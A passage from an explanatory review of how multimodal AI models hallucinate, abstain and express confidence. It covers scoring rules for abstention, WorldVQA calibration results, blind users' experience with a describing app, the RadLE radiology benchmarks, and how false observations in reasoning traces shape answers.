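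Later researchers have taught models more specific replies. Ahmed and colleagues trained them to decline to answer when the image is missing or wrong, and Jang and Kim rewarded small models for choosing the reply that fits the level of ambiguity. *Clarify or Answer* (2026) trains a model to ask for clarification when the answer depends on something outside the picture. With instructions alone, the model nearly always gave a direct but wrong answer.

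*Reading Between the Lines* (2025) addresses misread text, such as a 50 mph sign read as 60. It trains small probes on a model's hidden states or attention to decide when the model should abstain, because the model's output probabilities are unreliable.

### Scoring a model that may decline

Plain accuracy is the share of all questions that a model answers correctly. It treats "I can't read the date" and a wrong date as equally bad. Two other measures separate them. Coverage is the share of questions that the model answers at all, and risk is the share of those answers that are wrong. With $R$ right answers, $W$ wrong ones and $N$ questions,

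$$\text{coverage} = \frac{R+W}{N}, \qquad \text{risk} = \frac{W}{R+W}.$$

A model can lower its risk by answering only the easiest questions, so neither number is enough by itself. A single score can combine them by subtracting a cost $c$ for each wrong answer:

$$\text{score} = \frac{R - cW}{N}.$$

Suppose two models read the expiry date in 100 photographs. The first always answers and gets 70 right and 30 wrong. The second answers 70 times, gets 63 right and 7 wrong, and declines the other 30. The second model's coverage is 70%, compared with 100% for the first, and its risk is 10%, compared with 30%.

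| Cost of a wrong answer | Bold model (%) | Cautious model (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 70 | 63 |
| 0.3 | 61 | 60.9 |
| 1 | 40 | 56 |
| 3 | −20 | 42 |

With no penalty for wrong answers, the score equals accuracy and the bold model scores higher. It has 7 more right answers but 23 more wrong ones, so the cautious model scores higher once the penalty for each wrong answer exceeds 7/23, or about 0.3. The right penalty depends on the harm a wrong answer could do, so it is lower for a tin of soup than for an allergy warning.

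The same formula explains why accuracy rewards guessing. If an answer has a probability $p$ of being right, giving it adds $p - c(1-p)$ to the expected number of points, while declining adds nothing. Answering therefore pays when

$$p > \frac{c}{1+c}.$$

If wrong answers carry no penalty, a model should answer whenever it has any chance of being right. With a penalty of 3, it should answer only if it is more than 75% likely to be right, and with a penalty of 9, only if it is more than 90% likely. Accuracy alone does not penalize wrong answers, so a model trained or selected for it has no reason to decline. When there is a penalty, the model also has to estimate $p$, its probability of being right, correctly.

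### Overconfidence on WorldVQA

*WorldVQA* (Zhou, Shao and colleagues, 2026) tested how often models decline to answer and how well they estimate their chances of being right. Its 3,500 questions ask for the name of something in a picture, such as a bird, a landmark or a product. The name has to be specific, so "dog" is wrong for a Bichon Frise. Gemini 3 Pro had the highest accuracy, 47.4%.

GPT-5.2 answered 28.0% of the questions correctly, declined 5.4% and got the other 66.6% wrong. GPT-5.1 answered 24.5% correctly, declined 16.3% and got 59.2% wrong. If a correct answer earns one point, GPT-5.1 overtakes GPT-5.2 when the penalty for a wrong answer reaches about 0.47 points. At that penalty, both scores are below zero, so a model that declined every question would do better. The Decoder's *Best multimodal models still can't crack 50 percent* mentions a similar outcome on another benchmark,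 AA Omniscience, where only four of 40 models had a positive score.

GPT-5.1 declined to answer more often than GPT-5.2, but it was wrong on about 71% of the questions it did answer, practically the same risk as GPT-5.2. This doesn't support Zhou and colleagues' interpretation that GPT-5.1 answers only when certain.

In a separate test, the researchers asked for a best guess and a confidence between 0 and 100%. They grouped the answers by confidence into $M$ bins and calculated the expected calibration error,

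$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{|B_m|}{N}\,\big|\text{acc}(B_m) - \text{conf}(B_m)\big|,$$

where $|B_m|$ is the number of answers in a bin, $\text{acc}$ the share that are right and $\text{conf}$ their average confidence. For example, suppose a model states 95% for 80 answers and 60% for another 20, and half of each group is right. The gaps are 45 and 10 points, and their weighted average is 38 points.

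This is close to the best result, 37.9% for Kimi K2.5. The error was 42.3% for GPT-5.1, 44.0% for Gemini 3 Pro and 69.0% for the standard version of Qwen3-VL-235B. Gemini 3 Pro gave a confidence of at least 95% for more than 85% of questions. If its accuracy was about the same as in the main test, at least 44% of these answers were wrong, even if every correct answer was among them.

A model that is right half the time and always states 50% confidence has a calibration error of zero, but a user can't tell which of its answers to trust. Zhou and colleagues therefore also measured how steeply accuracy rises with confidence, where 1 is ideal. Kimi K2.5 scored 0.550 and GPT-5.1 scored 0.396. The researchers praise GPT-5.1 as the only model that clearly used low confidence values, but by this measure its confidence distinguished right from wrong answers less well than Kimi's did.

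The choice of questions exaggerates the overconfidence. The researchers removed every question that all five models in a preliminary test had answered correctly, and kept only some of the other easy ones. A model whose confidence is accurate for ordinary pictures would look overconfident on the remaining questions. Moonshot AI, which built the benchmark, also makes Kimi K2.5, so an outside test of Kimi K2.5's favourable result would be useful.

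*Seeing is Believing, but How Much?* (2025) also found overconfidence in most models on other tests, but OpenAI's o3 was well calibrated on all the tasks, which included mathematics problems with pictures. Models trained to reason about images were generally better calibrated than the others. Their confidence might still mislead users on other kinds of questions, such as those about altered animals and logos, where Vo and colleagues found high confidence in mostly wrong answers.

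### What blind users ask

Gonzalez Penuela, Jung and colleagues (2026), in *How Multimodal Large Language Models Support Access to Visual Information*, studied how blind and low-vision people use such a model in daily life. For two weeks, 20 participants used an app that described their photographs in one sentence and then answered questions. The app ran on GPT-4o and worked much like existing apps such as Seeing AI. The participants made 551 entries in late 2024, about two thirds of them in homes.

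Participants most often wanted to identify something or read text. They asked about medicines and doses, cooking instructions, allergens and whether food was done. One participant, a professional athlete, used the app to check that her guide dog was still nearby while she ran on a treadmill. Another asked about his own clay sculptures to learn how a sighted person would interpret them.

The one-sentence descriptions were accurate, with no false details in 91.8% of cases. The answers to follow-up questions were much worse. The researchers judged that the photograph contained enough information for 549 of the 626 questions, and sorted the replies to these:

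| Reply | All answerable questions (549) | Questions about text and graphics (156) |
|---|---|---|
| Correct, or incomplete but not false | 346 (63.0%) | 64 (41.0%) |
| Partly or wholly false | 122 (22.2%) | 54 (34.6%) |
| Declined | 59 (10.8%) | 28 (17.9%) |
| Ignored the question or technical failure | 22 (4.0%) | 10 (6.4%) |

The rates are higher if they include only questions the app answered. Of those answers, 26% contained something false, rising to 46% for text and graphics. The errors included wrong cooking times and doses, such as 100 mg instead of 200 mg. Text on packaging was also difficult for older apps. Gonzalez Penuela and colleagues cite a study in which two such apps recognised every word in printed material like magazines but only 13% of the words on curved surfaces like pill bottles.

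The researchers suggest that training on human ratings teaches models to give plausible answers rather than admit doubt. Their study doesn't test this, and there is a simpler explanation for at least part of the difference. A model writing a one-sentence description can describe whatever is obvious, whereas users often ask about small print. Current models may also read text better than GPT-4o did in 2024. On the other hand, the error rates exclude the 77 questions that couldn't be answered from the photograph, where a model has the most opportunity to invent something.

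### How users find errors they cannot see

Participants usually discovered an error by acting on an answer, by asking a sighted person or because they already knew something about the subject. One asked whether a piece of cheese had blue mould and got the answer no, but a friend nearby saw some. Another got the wrong seat number on a plane and found out during boarding. A third, who was setting up a printer, disputed the app's answer that the printer had braille markings. People with some remaining sight can also check an app's output against what they see. In *NavSight in the Wild* (2026), a study of an app that highlights objects outdoors, all the low-vision participants noticed errors this way. One also grew suspicious when a pavement appeared as scattered pieces instead of a continuous line.

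None of these checks works well when the app reads a label and gives a wrong but plausible dose. Participants in the diary study rated their trust in the app 3.76 out of 5 on average, and only 26 of the 446 rated entries got a 1 or a 2. Low ratings typically followed errors that the participant had noticed, so the high average probably reflects many unnoticed errors. *Towards Understanding the Use of MLLM-Enabled Applications for Visual Interpretation* (2025) reports almost the same average, 3.75, from 60 entries, although one participant there "never fully trusted the app". In the larger study, one person gradually stopped checking the answers after the app had been right several times.

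These were all experienced users of such apps, and the researchers had told them not to make critical decisions based on the app alone. Beginners might check less. Even the experienced users found it tiring to ask repeatedly, and one compared getting all the information to "pulling teeth". This is a practical reason to avoid clarifying questions when a short list of the possibilities would do.

The app declined some questions, but often for the wrong reason. Most refusals to read text concerned private information, and they were inconsistent. It read one participant's letter in full, including details of his salary, but refused to read another's mail. When text was illegible, it tended to give a confident answer instead of declining. One participant wanted it to say "I can't be too sure" and then give its best guess. That would help only if the app expressed doubt more often when it was wrong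 than when it was right.

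## Diagnoses from medical images

Someone who asks a chatbot about an X-ray usually can't check the answer, because reading X-rays takes years of training. *Radiology's Last Exam (RadLE)* (Datta, Buchireddygari et al., 2025) describes patients who upload their scans and sometimes trust the model's reading over a doctor's. The researchers also surveyed ten radiologists and trainees and found widespread use of consumer chatbots for difficult scans.

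### Fifty difficult scans

Datta and colleagues collected cases from radiologists and trainees at several institutions to test such readings. Two experienced radiologists chose 50 of them: 24 CT scans, 13 MRI scans and 13 X-rays. Each image had to be enough by itself to establish a single diagnosis. The cases are much harder than a hospital's usual mix, so the scores don't apply to routine work. The researchers keep the images private, and a reverse image search found no public copies, so the models had probably not seen them in training.

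Each model received one image at a time, with the same instruction to give the most specific diagnosis in a single line, without explaining it or stating any uncertainty. The instruction contained no hint about the case, so the text-only model that outscored radiologists on chest X-rays could not have inferred the diagnosis from it. But the instruction also didn't let models abstain, so an unsure model had to guess.

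Four board-certified radiologists and four trainees diagnosed the same cases. Graders who didn't know whose answers they were reading gave one point for an exact diagnosis and half a point for a partly correct one. Each of the five models ran three times, in reasoning mode, on its public website in August 2025.

| Reader | Score (%) | 95% interval | Agreement between runs (κ) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Board-certified radiologists | 83 | 75–90 | – |
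| Trainees | 45 | 39–52 | – |
| GPT-5 | 30 | 20–42 | 0.64 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 29 | 19–39 | 0.53 |
| o3 | 23 | 14–33 | 0.61 |
| Grok-4 | 12 | 6–19 | 0.41 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 1 | 0–3 | −0.01 |

The gap between the models and the radiologists is far too large to be due to chance in a small sample. The trainees' overall score of 45% is less certain, because it conflicts with the paper's own breakdown. Trainees scored 57% on CT scans, 58% on MRI scans and 53% on X-rays, which makes about 56% overall.

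More reasoning did not help GPT-5. Through the API, it scored 25% at low reasoning effort, 25% at medium and 26% at high, a difference of half a case, while its average response time rose from 10 to 66 seconds.

### Did the models repeat their answers?

The last column of the table measures how well the scores from two runs of the same model agree. In its simplest form, this measure, called kappa, is

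$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e},$$

where $p_o$ is the share of cases on which the two runs agree and $p_e$ is the share on which they would agree by chance. Perfect agreement gives 1 and chance agreement gives 0. Datta and colleagues used a version that treats a difference of half a point as less serious than a full point.

Claude Opus 4.1 was very consistent, in that it failed almost every case in every run. The paper calls it poorly reproducible because its kappa is about zero, but kappa is a poor measure of reproducibility when results vary so little. Suppose one run gets only the seventh case right and another gets only the thirty-first. The two runs agree on 48 of 50 cases, or 96%. Two runs with one success each would agree on 96.08% by chance, so kappa is −0.02, the lowest value that the paper reports for Claude.

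Kappa also measures agreement between scores rather than diagnoses. If a model reports pneumonia in one run and a blood clot in the next, and both are wrong, it scores zero both times, which counts as agreement. GPT-5's kappa of 0.64 may therefore overstate how consistently it gives the same diagnosis.

### Cysts in normal kidneys

One of the 50 cases is an intravenous urogram, an X-ray taken after an injected dye has reached the kidneys and bladder. Radiologists could clearly see a ureterocele, a swelling at the lower end of the left ureter (the tube that carries urine from the kidney) that bulged into the bladder. Both kidneys looked normal.

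GPT-5 missed the bulge. In its reasoning trace, it described multiple cysts with a spider-like pattern in both kidneys, and it diagnosed autosomal dominant polycystic kidney disease, an inherited disease in which cysts gradually destroy the kidneys. The argument was medically sound, since large cysts can stretch the kidney's drainage channels into a spider shape on a urogram, but the image showed no cysts. Checking the reasoning without looking at the image would not have revealed the error.

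Datta and colleagues don't discuss what treatment might have followed. A ureterocele can block the flow of urine and cause infections, and a urologist can often open it with an instrument passed through the urethra. Polycystic kidney disease has no cure. Doctors mainly control the patient's blood pressure, sometimes prescribe a drug that slows the disease but can harm the liver, and may offer to test relatives. A careful doctor would first order an ultrasound, which should show no cysts, so the misdiagnosis is more likely to frighten the family and delay treatment of a blockage than to lead to treatment for the wrong disease.

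### Six classes of error

Datta and colleagues read the models' reasoning traces and sorted the errors into six classes. They illustrate each class with a case that GPT-5 got wrong.

| Class | What goes wrong | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Under-detection | The model misses a visible finding | The ureterocele |
| Over-detection | It reports a finding that is absent | The kidney cysts |
| Mislocalisation | It puts a real finding in the wrong place | It saw a cyst in the middle of the chest but didn't place it in the heart |
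| Misinterpretation | It explains a real finding wrongly | It noticed a raised collarbone but diagnosed a dislocation of a different joint |
| Premature closure | It settles on a diagnosis before considering others | It diagnosed nerve damage in the brainstem from one abnormal area and missed a congenital syndrome |
| Discordance | The conclusion contradicts the findings | It described overinflated lungs, then called the X-ray normal |

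Over-detection is another name for hallucination. The first three classes concern what the model detected, and the next two concern how it interpreted those findings. This distinction matters for correcting errors because a second round of reasoning might fix a premature diagnosis but can't easily recover a ureterocele that the model never detected.

The researchers also describe four biases that can lead to these errors. In one, GPT-5 tended to mistake rare chest malformations for common acute illnesses such as pneumonia, perhaps because these illnesses dominate public collections of scans. This resembles answering "four" when asked how many legs a five-legged dog has. In another, GPT-5 found both abnormal bone connections in a patient's foot but named only one in its diagnosis, probably because the test's instruction asked for a single answer.

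The paper doesn't report how often each of these classes occurred, so its remark that under-detection was especially prevalent is an impression. The method also assumes that a reasoning trace shows where the model went wrong. If the ureterocele is missing from the trace, a reader can't tell whether the model failed to detect it or detected it and gave it no weight.

### Gemini 3 Pro and the models of 2026

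In November 2025, Datta, Buchireddygari and colleagues repeated the test with a new model, Gemini 3 Pro (*Gemini 3.0 Pro Surpasses Radiology Trainees on Radiology's Last Exam (RadLE)*). It scored 51% in a single run on Google's website. Three runs through the programming interface gave 59, 52 and 60%, an average of 57%.

The improvement over GPT-5's 30% is large, but the title's claim about trainees is weakly supported. It relies on the trainee score of 45%, which has an interval that reaches 52%. If the trainees actually scored 56%, as the breakdown by type of scan implies, Gemini 3 Pro roughly matched them.

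One of the new successes was a case of acute appendicitis. GPT-5 had wavered between Crohn's disease and two forms of intussusception, in which one piece of the intestine slides into the next, and reported one of these diagnoses, but all three were wrong. Gemini 3 Pro located the appendix, described its swollen wall and the inflamed fat around it, and ruled out five other conditions. An inflamed appendix can burst if treatment comes late, so GPT-5's error could have been more dangerous than the one about the kidneys. The researchers chose this case to illustrate the improvement, so it doesn't show how often Gemini 3 Pro reasons this well.

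A second version of the benchmark measures whether models' confidence reflects how likely they are to be wrong. According to The Decoder's *AI chatbots reading X-rays can be dangerously confident even when they're wrong*, RadLE 2.0 has 200 cases and compares 16 models with a panel of radiologists. Each answer includes a confidence rating from 0 to 4, and "I don't know" is allowed. A correct answer with high confidence earns full points, a wrong answer with high confidence loses the same number, and declining to answer earns nothing.

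The radiologists scored 988.7 of 2,000 possible points. Claude Fable 5 scored highest among the models, with 758. A reader who answered every case with full confidence would need to be right about 75% of the time to match the radiologists' score, and about 69% to match Fable 5's. Gemini 3 Pro had the highest accuracy of the models, close to that of the radiologists, but scored lower than Fable 5. Several leading models misdiagnosed many cases with high confidence. Meta's Muse Spark 1.1 was the best at recognising when to hand a case to a radiologist.

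Open models and models trained for medicine did much worse. They attempted almost every case and were often wrong with medium or high confidence. Scores from the two versions of RadLE are not comparable because both the cases and the scoring changed. No RadLE scores seem to be public for the flagship models released in autumn 2026.

### Medical hallucination without images

General models also beat medical ones in *Medical Hallucinations in Foundation Models and Their Impact on Healthcare* (2025), which compared seven general models with four medical ones on seven tasks. The median share of answers without a hallucination was 76.6% for the general models and 51.3% for the medical ones. The paper's test statistic means the general model did better in 27 of the 28 possible pairings.

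This doesn't prove that medical training makes a model worse. The medical models in the study included small ones built on early open models, and the general ones included some of the strongest commercial models of their time. A fair test would compare the same model before and after medical training.

The study also provides little evidence about images. Its tasks match those of Med-HALT, a text benchmark. Three of them concern exam questions, where a model has to judge a suggested answer, notice that no option is right or recognise that a question is nonsense. In the other four, the model has to match medical articles with their titles and web links. A model that invents a link is hallucinating, but that error has little in common with reporting a cyst that isn't in the image.

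In another part of the study, seven medically trained annotators marked errors in what five models wrote about 20 published hospital cases. The case records contained scans, but GPT-4o had summarised these in words, and the tasks mainly tested how the models used the written record. GPT-4o hallucinated in 24.6% of its attempts to put events in order, while o1 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet did not hallucinate when predicting diagnoses. The annotators often disagreed about the type of error, and their agreement was 0.272 on a scale from 0 to 1.

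Reasoning prompts, such as "Let's think step by step", significantly reduced hallucinations in 86.4% of the comparisons. With such a prompt, Gemini 2.5 Pro's accuracy rose from 87.6% to more than 97%. The paper attributes the effect to self-verification, because a model that writes out its reasoning can detect contradictions. A text question already contains everything the model needs to compare, but with a scan the model first has to detect the finding, which could explain why extra reasoning helped GPT-5 so little on RadLE.

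The two results are compatible because GPT-5 reasoned even at its lowest setting, while the prompts were compared with direct answers. Reasoning may also help with images if it follows a useful order. The paper cites a method that makes a model identify the anatomy in a chest X-ray or CT scan, then look for abnormalities, then write the report. The method reduced the most serious hallucinations by 38% compared with conventional report writing.

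The study's survey covered AI tools in general. Its summary reports that 91.8% of 70 clinicians had encountered medical hallucinations and that 84.7% thought these could harm patients. But only 23 of the 75 participants were physicians, while 29 were medical researchers and 15 were data scientists or analysts. The detailed results mention just 37 people who had encountered hallucinations, which is hard to reconcile with 91.8%. Literature reviews were the most common setting, with 38 mentions, compared with 15 for diagnosing patients. Of the 59 people who rated the effect of hallucinations, 7 called it high or very high. Fifty-one respondents said they checked doubtful output against other sources.

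### Do larger models make more confident errors?

*Model Scaling Diverges Clinical Accuracy and Safety in Radiology* (Yesil, December 2026) reports that larger models, longer inputs and more computing raise average accuracy but also the risk of confident errors that contradict the evidence. It appears to be based on *Safety and accuracy diverge across deployment conditions in clinical large language models* (Wind, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026). That study's 200 multiple-choice questions describe radiology cases in words, without images, and its results are more favourable to the models than Yesil's report suggests.

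Wind and colleagues tested 34 models. In one condition, a model received only the question. In others, it also received either an explanation by a clinician who knew the correct answer or text from the radiology website Radiopaedia, which a program retrieved in a single search or through a longer search-and-reasoning process. A radiologist marked which wrong options could cause serious harm. An error counted as dangerously overconfident if the model chose one of these options and mostly kept choosing it when asked the same question repeatedly.

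| What the model received | Correct (%) | High-risk errors (%) | Contradictions (%) | Dangerously overconfident (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Question only | 73.5 | 12.0 | 12.7 | 8.0 |
| Clinician's explanation | 94.1 | 2.6 | 2.3 | 1.6 |
| Text from a single search | 76.0 | 9.6 | 11.7 | 5.7 |
| Report from a longer search | 78.1 | 10.3 | 9.0 | 8.0 |
| As much retrieved text as fits | 74.0 | 10.6 | 11.6 | 6.0 |

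The longer search comes closest to supporting Yesil's claim. Compared with the single search, it raised accuracy and dangerous overconfidence. But contradictions fell, and overconfidence was no higher than with the question alone. Filling the input with text lowered both kinds of error slightly, and asking eight of the models several times and taking a majority vote changed the rates by less than a point. The study can't isolate the effect of model size either, because the larger models differed from the smaller ones in design and training.

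"Contradiction" here means that the chosen option conflicts with the clinician's explanation, which the model saw only in some conditions. When the model received only the question, a contradiction does not show that it ignored the explanation.

Most importantly for doctors, models given only the question were nearly as confident in their high-risk errors (87.8% on average) as in their correct answers (94.9%). Confidence was measured by how consistently the models repeated an answer, so a doctor who asked again to check the answer would get little warning. Wind and colleagues leave open whether this also applies to images, but the confident misdiagnoses on RadLE 2.0 suggest that it might.

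### Where models match specialists

On some tests with images, general models have done as well as specialists. Datta and colleagues cite a study in which OpenAI's o1 scored 59% on case quizzes from the Radiological Society of North America, which was not significantly different from expert radiologists. Morton reports in *LLMs perform well on Japanese radiology board exam* that o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro did best of eight models on that exam and had improved a great deal since 2024. But o3 scored 23% on RadLE. RadLE's cases are harder, and exam questions may also include a patient's history and a list of options. Including the history is realistic, since a radiologist normally knows why a patient needs a scan, but both the history and the options let a model score well while relying less on the image.

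Specialised systems have narrower tasks, such as finding one kind of abnormality in one kind of scan. The review *Human and Artificial Intelligence in Radiology* concludes that they can match or exceed people on such tasks, but that evidence from real hospitals and of benefits for patients is still limited. A failure by GPT-5 on a rare kidney condition is therefore weak evidence about the accuracy of a program that only looks for bleeding in the brain, though such a program can't answer an open question about a urogram.

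### When a doctor reviews the answer

In practice, the model's reading may be a draft that a radiologist corrects. *AI Drafts Cut Radiology Report Errors* (Yesil, 2026) describes an evaluation with more than 20,000 CT and chest X-ray images, in which radiologists made significantly fewer major errors when they drafted reports with Aidoc's First Read. This is the most encouraging result for review by a doctor, because the evaluation measured errors in the final report and not just the model's output. The lower total could still include new errors that radiologists accepted from a wrong draft.

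The quality of the review depends on the reviewer, who can be overconfident too. גואטה (2026), in *80% ביטחון, רק 37% הצלחה*, a Hebrew news article, describes a study from Haifa in which professionals got only about 37% of difficult X-ray cases right while remaining very confident. Such a reviewer would not reliably catch a model's errors on difficult scans, where review is also most needed.

Regular use of AI may also weaken the skill a reviewer needs. The Decoder mentions a Polish study of doctors who used AI to find precancerous growths during colonoscopies. Their detection rate without AI was 28.4% before they started using it and 22.4% afterward. The study was observational, so other changes over the same period could have contributed.

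None of these results shows how often doctors follow a model that has invented or missed a finding. The review *Human–AI interaction and collaboration in radiology* (2026) notes that most studies test the algorithm alone instead of its interaction with radiologists. A direct test would give doctors the same scans with a correct draft, a wrong draft or none, and count how often the wrong draft changed a diagnosis they would otherwise have got right. It should also count invented and missed findings separately, because a doctor who reads "cysts in both kidneys" knows where to look, while a draft that omits the ureterocele gives no reason to examine the bladder again.

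A model could help direct a doctor's attention by rating its confidence in its own report. In *Calibrated Confidence Expression for Radiology Report Generation* (2026), the original model's ratings were almost useless for this. Outputs rated at least 6 had an average quality score of 0.426, and those rated 10, the maximum, averaged 0.447. After training that rewarded accurate ratings, the averages were 0.471 and 0.642, so high confidence had become a sign of quality. But only 53 outputs were rated 10, compared with 4,634 rated at least 6, so a doctor would still have to check nearly all of them.

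## Reasoning that starts from a false observation

GPT-5 diagnosed an inherited kidney disease by reasoning logically from cysts that were not in the X-ray. The same can happen in any reasoning trace, the text a model writes before its final answer. Once the trace contains a false observation, the model uses that observation as input for everything it writes afterwards.

### A valid argument from a cable that isn't there

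Suppose a user sends the photograph of the kitchen table and asks, "Will this keyboard work with a computer that has no Bluetooth?" The keyboard has no cable, and a Bluetooth symbol on its edge suggests that the answer is no. But a dark scratch in the table runs up to the keyboard, and the model writes:

1. A cable runs from the left side of the keyboard.
2. A keyboard with a cable connects through the cable.
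3. So this keyboard connects through the cable.
4. A keyboard that connects through a cable doesn't need Bluetooth.
5. So this keyboard will work with your computer.

Only line 1 describes the photograph, and it is false. Lines 2 and 4 are general knowledge, line 3 follows from lines 1 and 2, and line 5 follows from lines 3 and 4. Valid steps guarantee a true conclusion only if the argument starts from true statements, so line 5 can be false.

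The conclusion can also sound more certain than the observation deserves. With "cable" already in the text, lines 3 and 5 are very likely continuations, even if the model was unsure about line 1. If line 1 is right with probability $p$ and the rest of the argument is sound, the answer is right with probability

$$p + (1-p)\,q,$$

where $q$ is the chance that the answer is right even though line 1 is wrong. (The keyboard might also work with a small USB receiver, for instance.) With $p = 0.7$ and $q = 0.2$, the result is 0.76, and adding more valid steps won't raise it. For yes-or-no questions $q$ can be fairly high, so a false observation often does no damage.

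### False captions that improved the answers

He, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *HIVE*, measured how false statements affect the final answer. They tested four vision-language models on yes-or-no questions in three steps:

1. A model writes several captions of the same image, with the same prompt and settings.
2. Three automatic checkers judge each caption, and their majority vote labels it faithful or hallucinated.
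3. The tested model answers the question with the image and a faithful caption, and again with the image and a hallucinated one.

The table shows how many percentage points higher or lower the accuracy was with the hallucinated caption.

| Images | GPT-4o | Claude 3 Sonnet | Gemini 2.0 Flash | Qwen-VL-Max |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyday photographs | +2.9 | −1.0 | +0.5 | −2.0 |
| Objects for a robot to grasp | +2.5 | +0.4 | +1.3 | +2.6 |
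| Skin lesions | +11.8 | +6.8 | +0.7 | +16.9 |
| Diseased tomato leaves | +14.7 | +17.2 | +8.3 | +9.8 |

The hallucinated captions did better in 14 of the 16 comparisons. In a parallel test on five tasks without images, hallucinated descriptions did better in 20 of 35 comparisons and worse in the other 15, by up to 13.8 points.

He and colleagues attribute the gains to the limited evidence in the images. A faithful caption describes only what is visible, while a hallucinated one suggests a hypothesis that the model can use. For one harmless skin growth, the faithful caption mentioned asymmetry and an irregular border, and the model wrongly diagnosed cancer. The hallucinated caption mentioned blood vessels typical of a harmless growth, and the model answered correctly. But if the growth had been a melanoma, the same invented vessels could have made the model miss it.

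Some of these captions may not have been false. The researchers count unverifiable statements as hallucinations, so a caption that correctly guesses the disease could get that label. In an example with a tomato leaf, both captions noted dark edges, and the one labelled a hallucination differed mainly in suggesting late blight, the correct diagnosis. Such correct guesses would explain why the gains were large for diseases and close to zero for everyday photographs, where there is less to diagnose. The checkers also made mistakes, agreeing with human labels on only 83.7% of 180 captions.

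It is also unclear whether the hallucinated captions helped compared with no caption, because the main results don't include scores for the image alone. The hallucinated captions may only have done less harm than the faithful ones. The gains also depended heavily on sampling temperature and model size. GPT-4o's gain of 11.8 points on skin lesions became a loss of 5.1 points when the captions were slightly less random (a sampling temperature of 0.3 instead of 0.6). Among three sizes of Qwen2.5-VL, hallucinated captions raised the accuracy of the middle one by 9.4 points but lowered that of the smallest by 6.2 points and the largest by 4.9 points.

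To test whether the models relied on the false details, He and colleagues took the cases that a model had solved with the hallucinated caption but not without it, and masked the invented words that it had used in its reasoning. Accuracy fell from nearly 100% to 38% for skin lesions and 36% for robot grasps, but only to 70% for tomato leaves. The answers depended on those words, although some decline was inevitable because the test included only cases the model had just solved.

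### Errors placed inside the reasoning

In HIVE, the false statement comes from a caption. In *Analyzing Reasoning Consistency in Large Multimodal Models under Cross-Modal Conflicts*, Zhu, Liang and colleagues (2026) put it in the reasoning trace instead. Their 100 questions about short videos had no answer options, so a lucky guess was less likely than in HIVE. In each trace, they replaced an object, attribute or relation with a plausible but wrong one, then had five small open models continue the reasoning.

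When the first step contained a false object, the models accepted it or invented details to justify it in 76 to 92% of cases, and their accuracy was 28 to 50%. When the third step contained the false object, accuracy was 44 to 71%. Zhu and colleagues attribute the difference to the correct text that comes before a later error.

False attributes did less damage. Keye-1.5-8B accepted a false attribute in the first step in 72% of cases but still answered 70% of the questions correctly, presumably because many answers didn't depend on that attribute. Models openly rejected a false statement in at most 7% of cases. More often, they ignored it and answered correctly without mentioning the contradiction.

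Errors that models make on their own seem to have similar effects. In *Seeing Through the Chain* (2026), answers were more likely to contain hallucinations when the trace did, and almost never did when the trace had none. A difficult picture could cause errors in both the trace and the answer, so the planted errors are clearer evidence that the trace affects the answer.

### Longer traces and attention to the image

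A model could avoid these errors by checking the image again, but its attention to the image tends to fade during a long trace, as it does during a long caption. In *More Thinking, Less Seeing?*, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2025) compared eight reasoning models with the ordinary Qwen2.5-VL models they were trained from. The reasoning models hallucinated more on five perception tests. They also attended less to the image and more to the instructions, especially in the deeper layers.

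This comparison can't separate the effect of long reasoning from that of the extra training, much of which concerned mathematics, so Liu and colleagues also varied the length of traces within the same model. They calculated the average difference between the model's internal states during long and short traces, then added a small multiple of this difference to its states, or subtracted it, as the model wrote. As the traces got longer, accuracy usually rose and then fell, as it did for some models on altered pictures of animals and logos. The best length was shorter for perception than for mathematics. Leaving the trace empty also lowered accuracy, so some reasoning helped even with perception.

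To measure this trade-off, they built RH-Bench, which has 500 reasoning questions and 500 perception questions. For each trace length, they recorded the accuracy on reasoning, $R$, and on perception, $H$, and rescaled both to between 0 and 1. They then sorted the $n$ lengths by $R$ and calculated the area under the resulting curve:

$$\text{RH-AUC} = \sum_{i=0}^{n-2} \frac{(R_{i+1}-R_i)(H_{i+1}+H_i)}{2}.$$

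Suppose three lengths give the $(R, H)$ pairs (0, 1), (0.6, 0.8) and (1, 0). The area is 0.54 + 0.16 = 0.70. If perception had dropped to 0.2 at the middle length, the area would be only 0.40, because the model would have lost most of its perception accuracy for a partial gain in reasoning.

The nine models had RH-AUC scores from 0.46 to 0.63. Ocean-R1-7B scored highest, and its accuracy was 62.3% on perception and 51.8% on reasoning. But RH-AUC is a poor guide for choosing a model. ThinkLite-VL-7B was more accurate than OpenVLThinker-7B on both perception (63.3% against 59.2%) and reasoning (50.4% against 48.9%), yet its RH-AUC was lower (0.52 against 0.54). RH-AUC is a rescaled area that partly reflects how accuracy changes with reasoning length, so it can rank a less accurate model higher.

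### When a model no longer needs the image

Later research confirms that attention to the image fades. *Look Light, Think Heavy* (2026) found that reasoning models favour their own text over the image during long traces. *Rethinking Visual Token Retention in Multimodal Reasoning* (Sammani and Deligiannis, 2026) found that attention to the image peaked within the first few tens of tokens and then declined in eight open models with 2 to 38 billion parameters.

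But less attention to the image doesn't have to make the answer worse. When Sammani and Deligiannis deleted all the visual tokens partway through the reply, removing up to 59% of the input, accuracy fell only very slightly. By then, the models had apparently extracted most of what they needed from the image.

Osaka, Taniguchi and colleagues (2026), in *What Keeps Vision-Language Models Looking at the Image?*, tested this more closely with Qwen2.5-VL-32B. They gave the model generated scenes of coloured objects and asked, for example, how many green objects were in the same quarter of the picture as the yellow star. Cutting off the model's access to the image lowered its accuracy if they did so before it had written down the colours, but caused no measurable loss if they did so afterwards.

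They also replaced the stored image information with that from a picture with a different correct count. Doing this before the model had written down the colours moved its answers towards the new count, but doing it afterwards had no measurable effect. The written colours may have replaced the image as the source of the answer, or the answer may already have been fixed by then. Either way, a false note would be hard to correct from the image later, so accurate early observations matter more than attention to the image at the end.

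Other researchers dispute that fading attention is the main cause of hallucination in reasoning. *Understanding and Mitigating Hallucinations in Multimodal Chain-of-Thought Models* (2026) identifies divergent thinking as a key cause. *Cognitive Pivot Points and Visual Anchoring* (2026) attributes hallucination to sudden drops in attention when the model is unsure how to continue, rather than to a gradual decline.

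### Changing the image or the trace

A reader can find false observations in a trace by comparing them with the picture. A correct observation is harder to interpret, because the model may have guessed it. The final answer doesn't reliably show whether the observations were accurate, since *Journey Before Destination* (2025) found correct answers after false observations and wrong answers after accurate ones.

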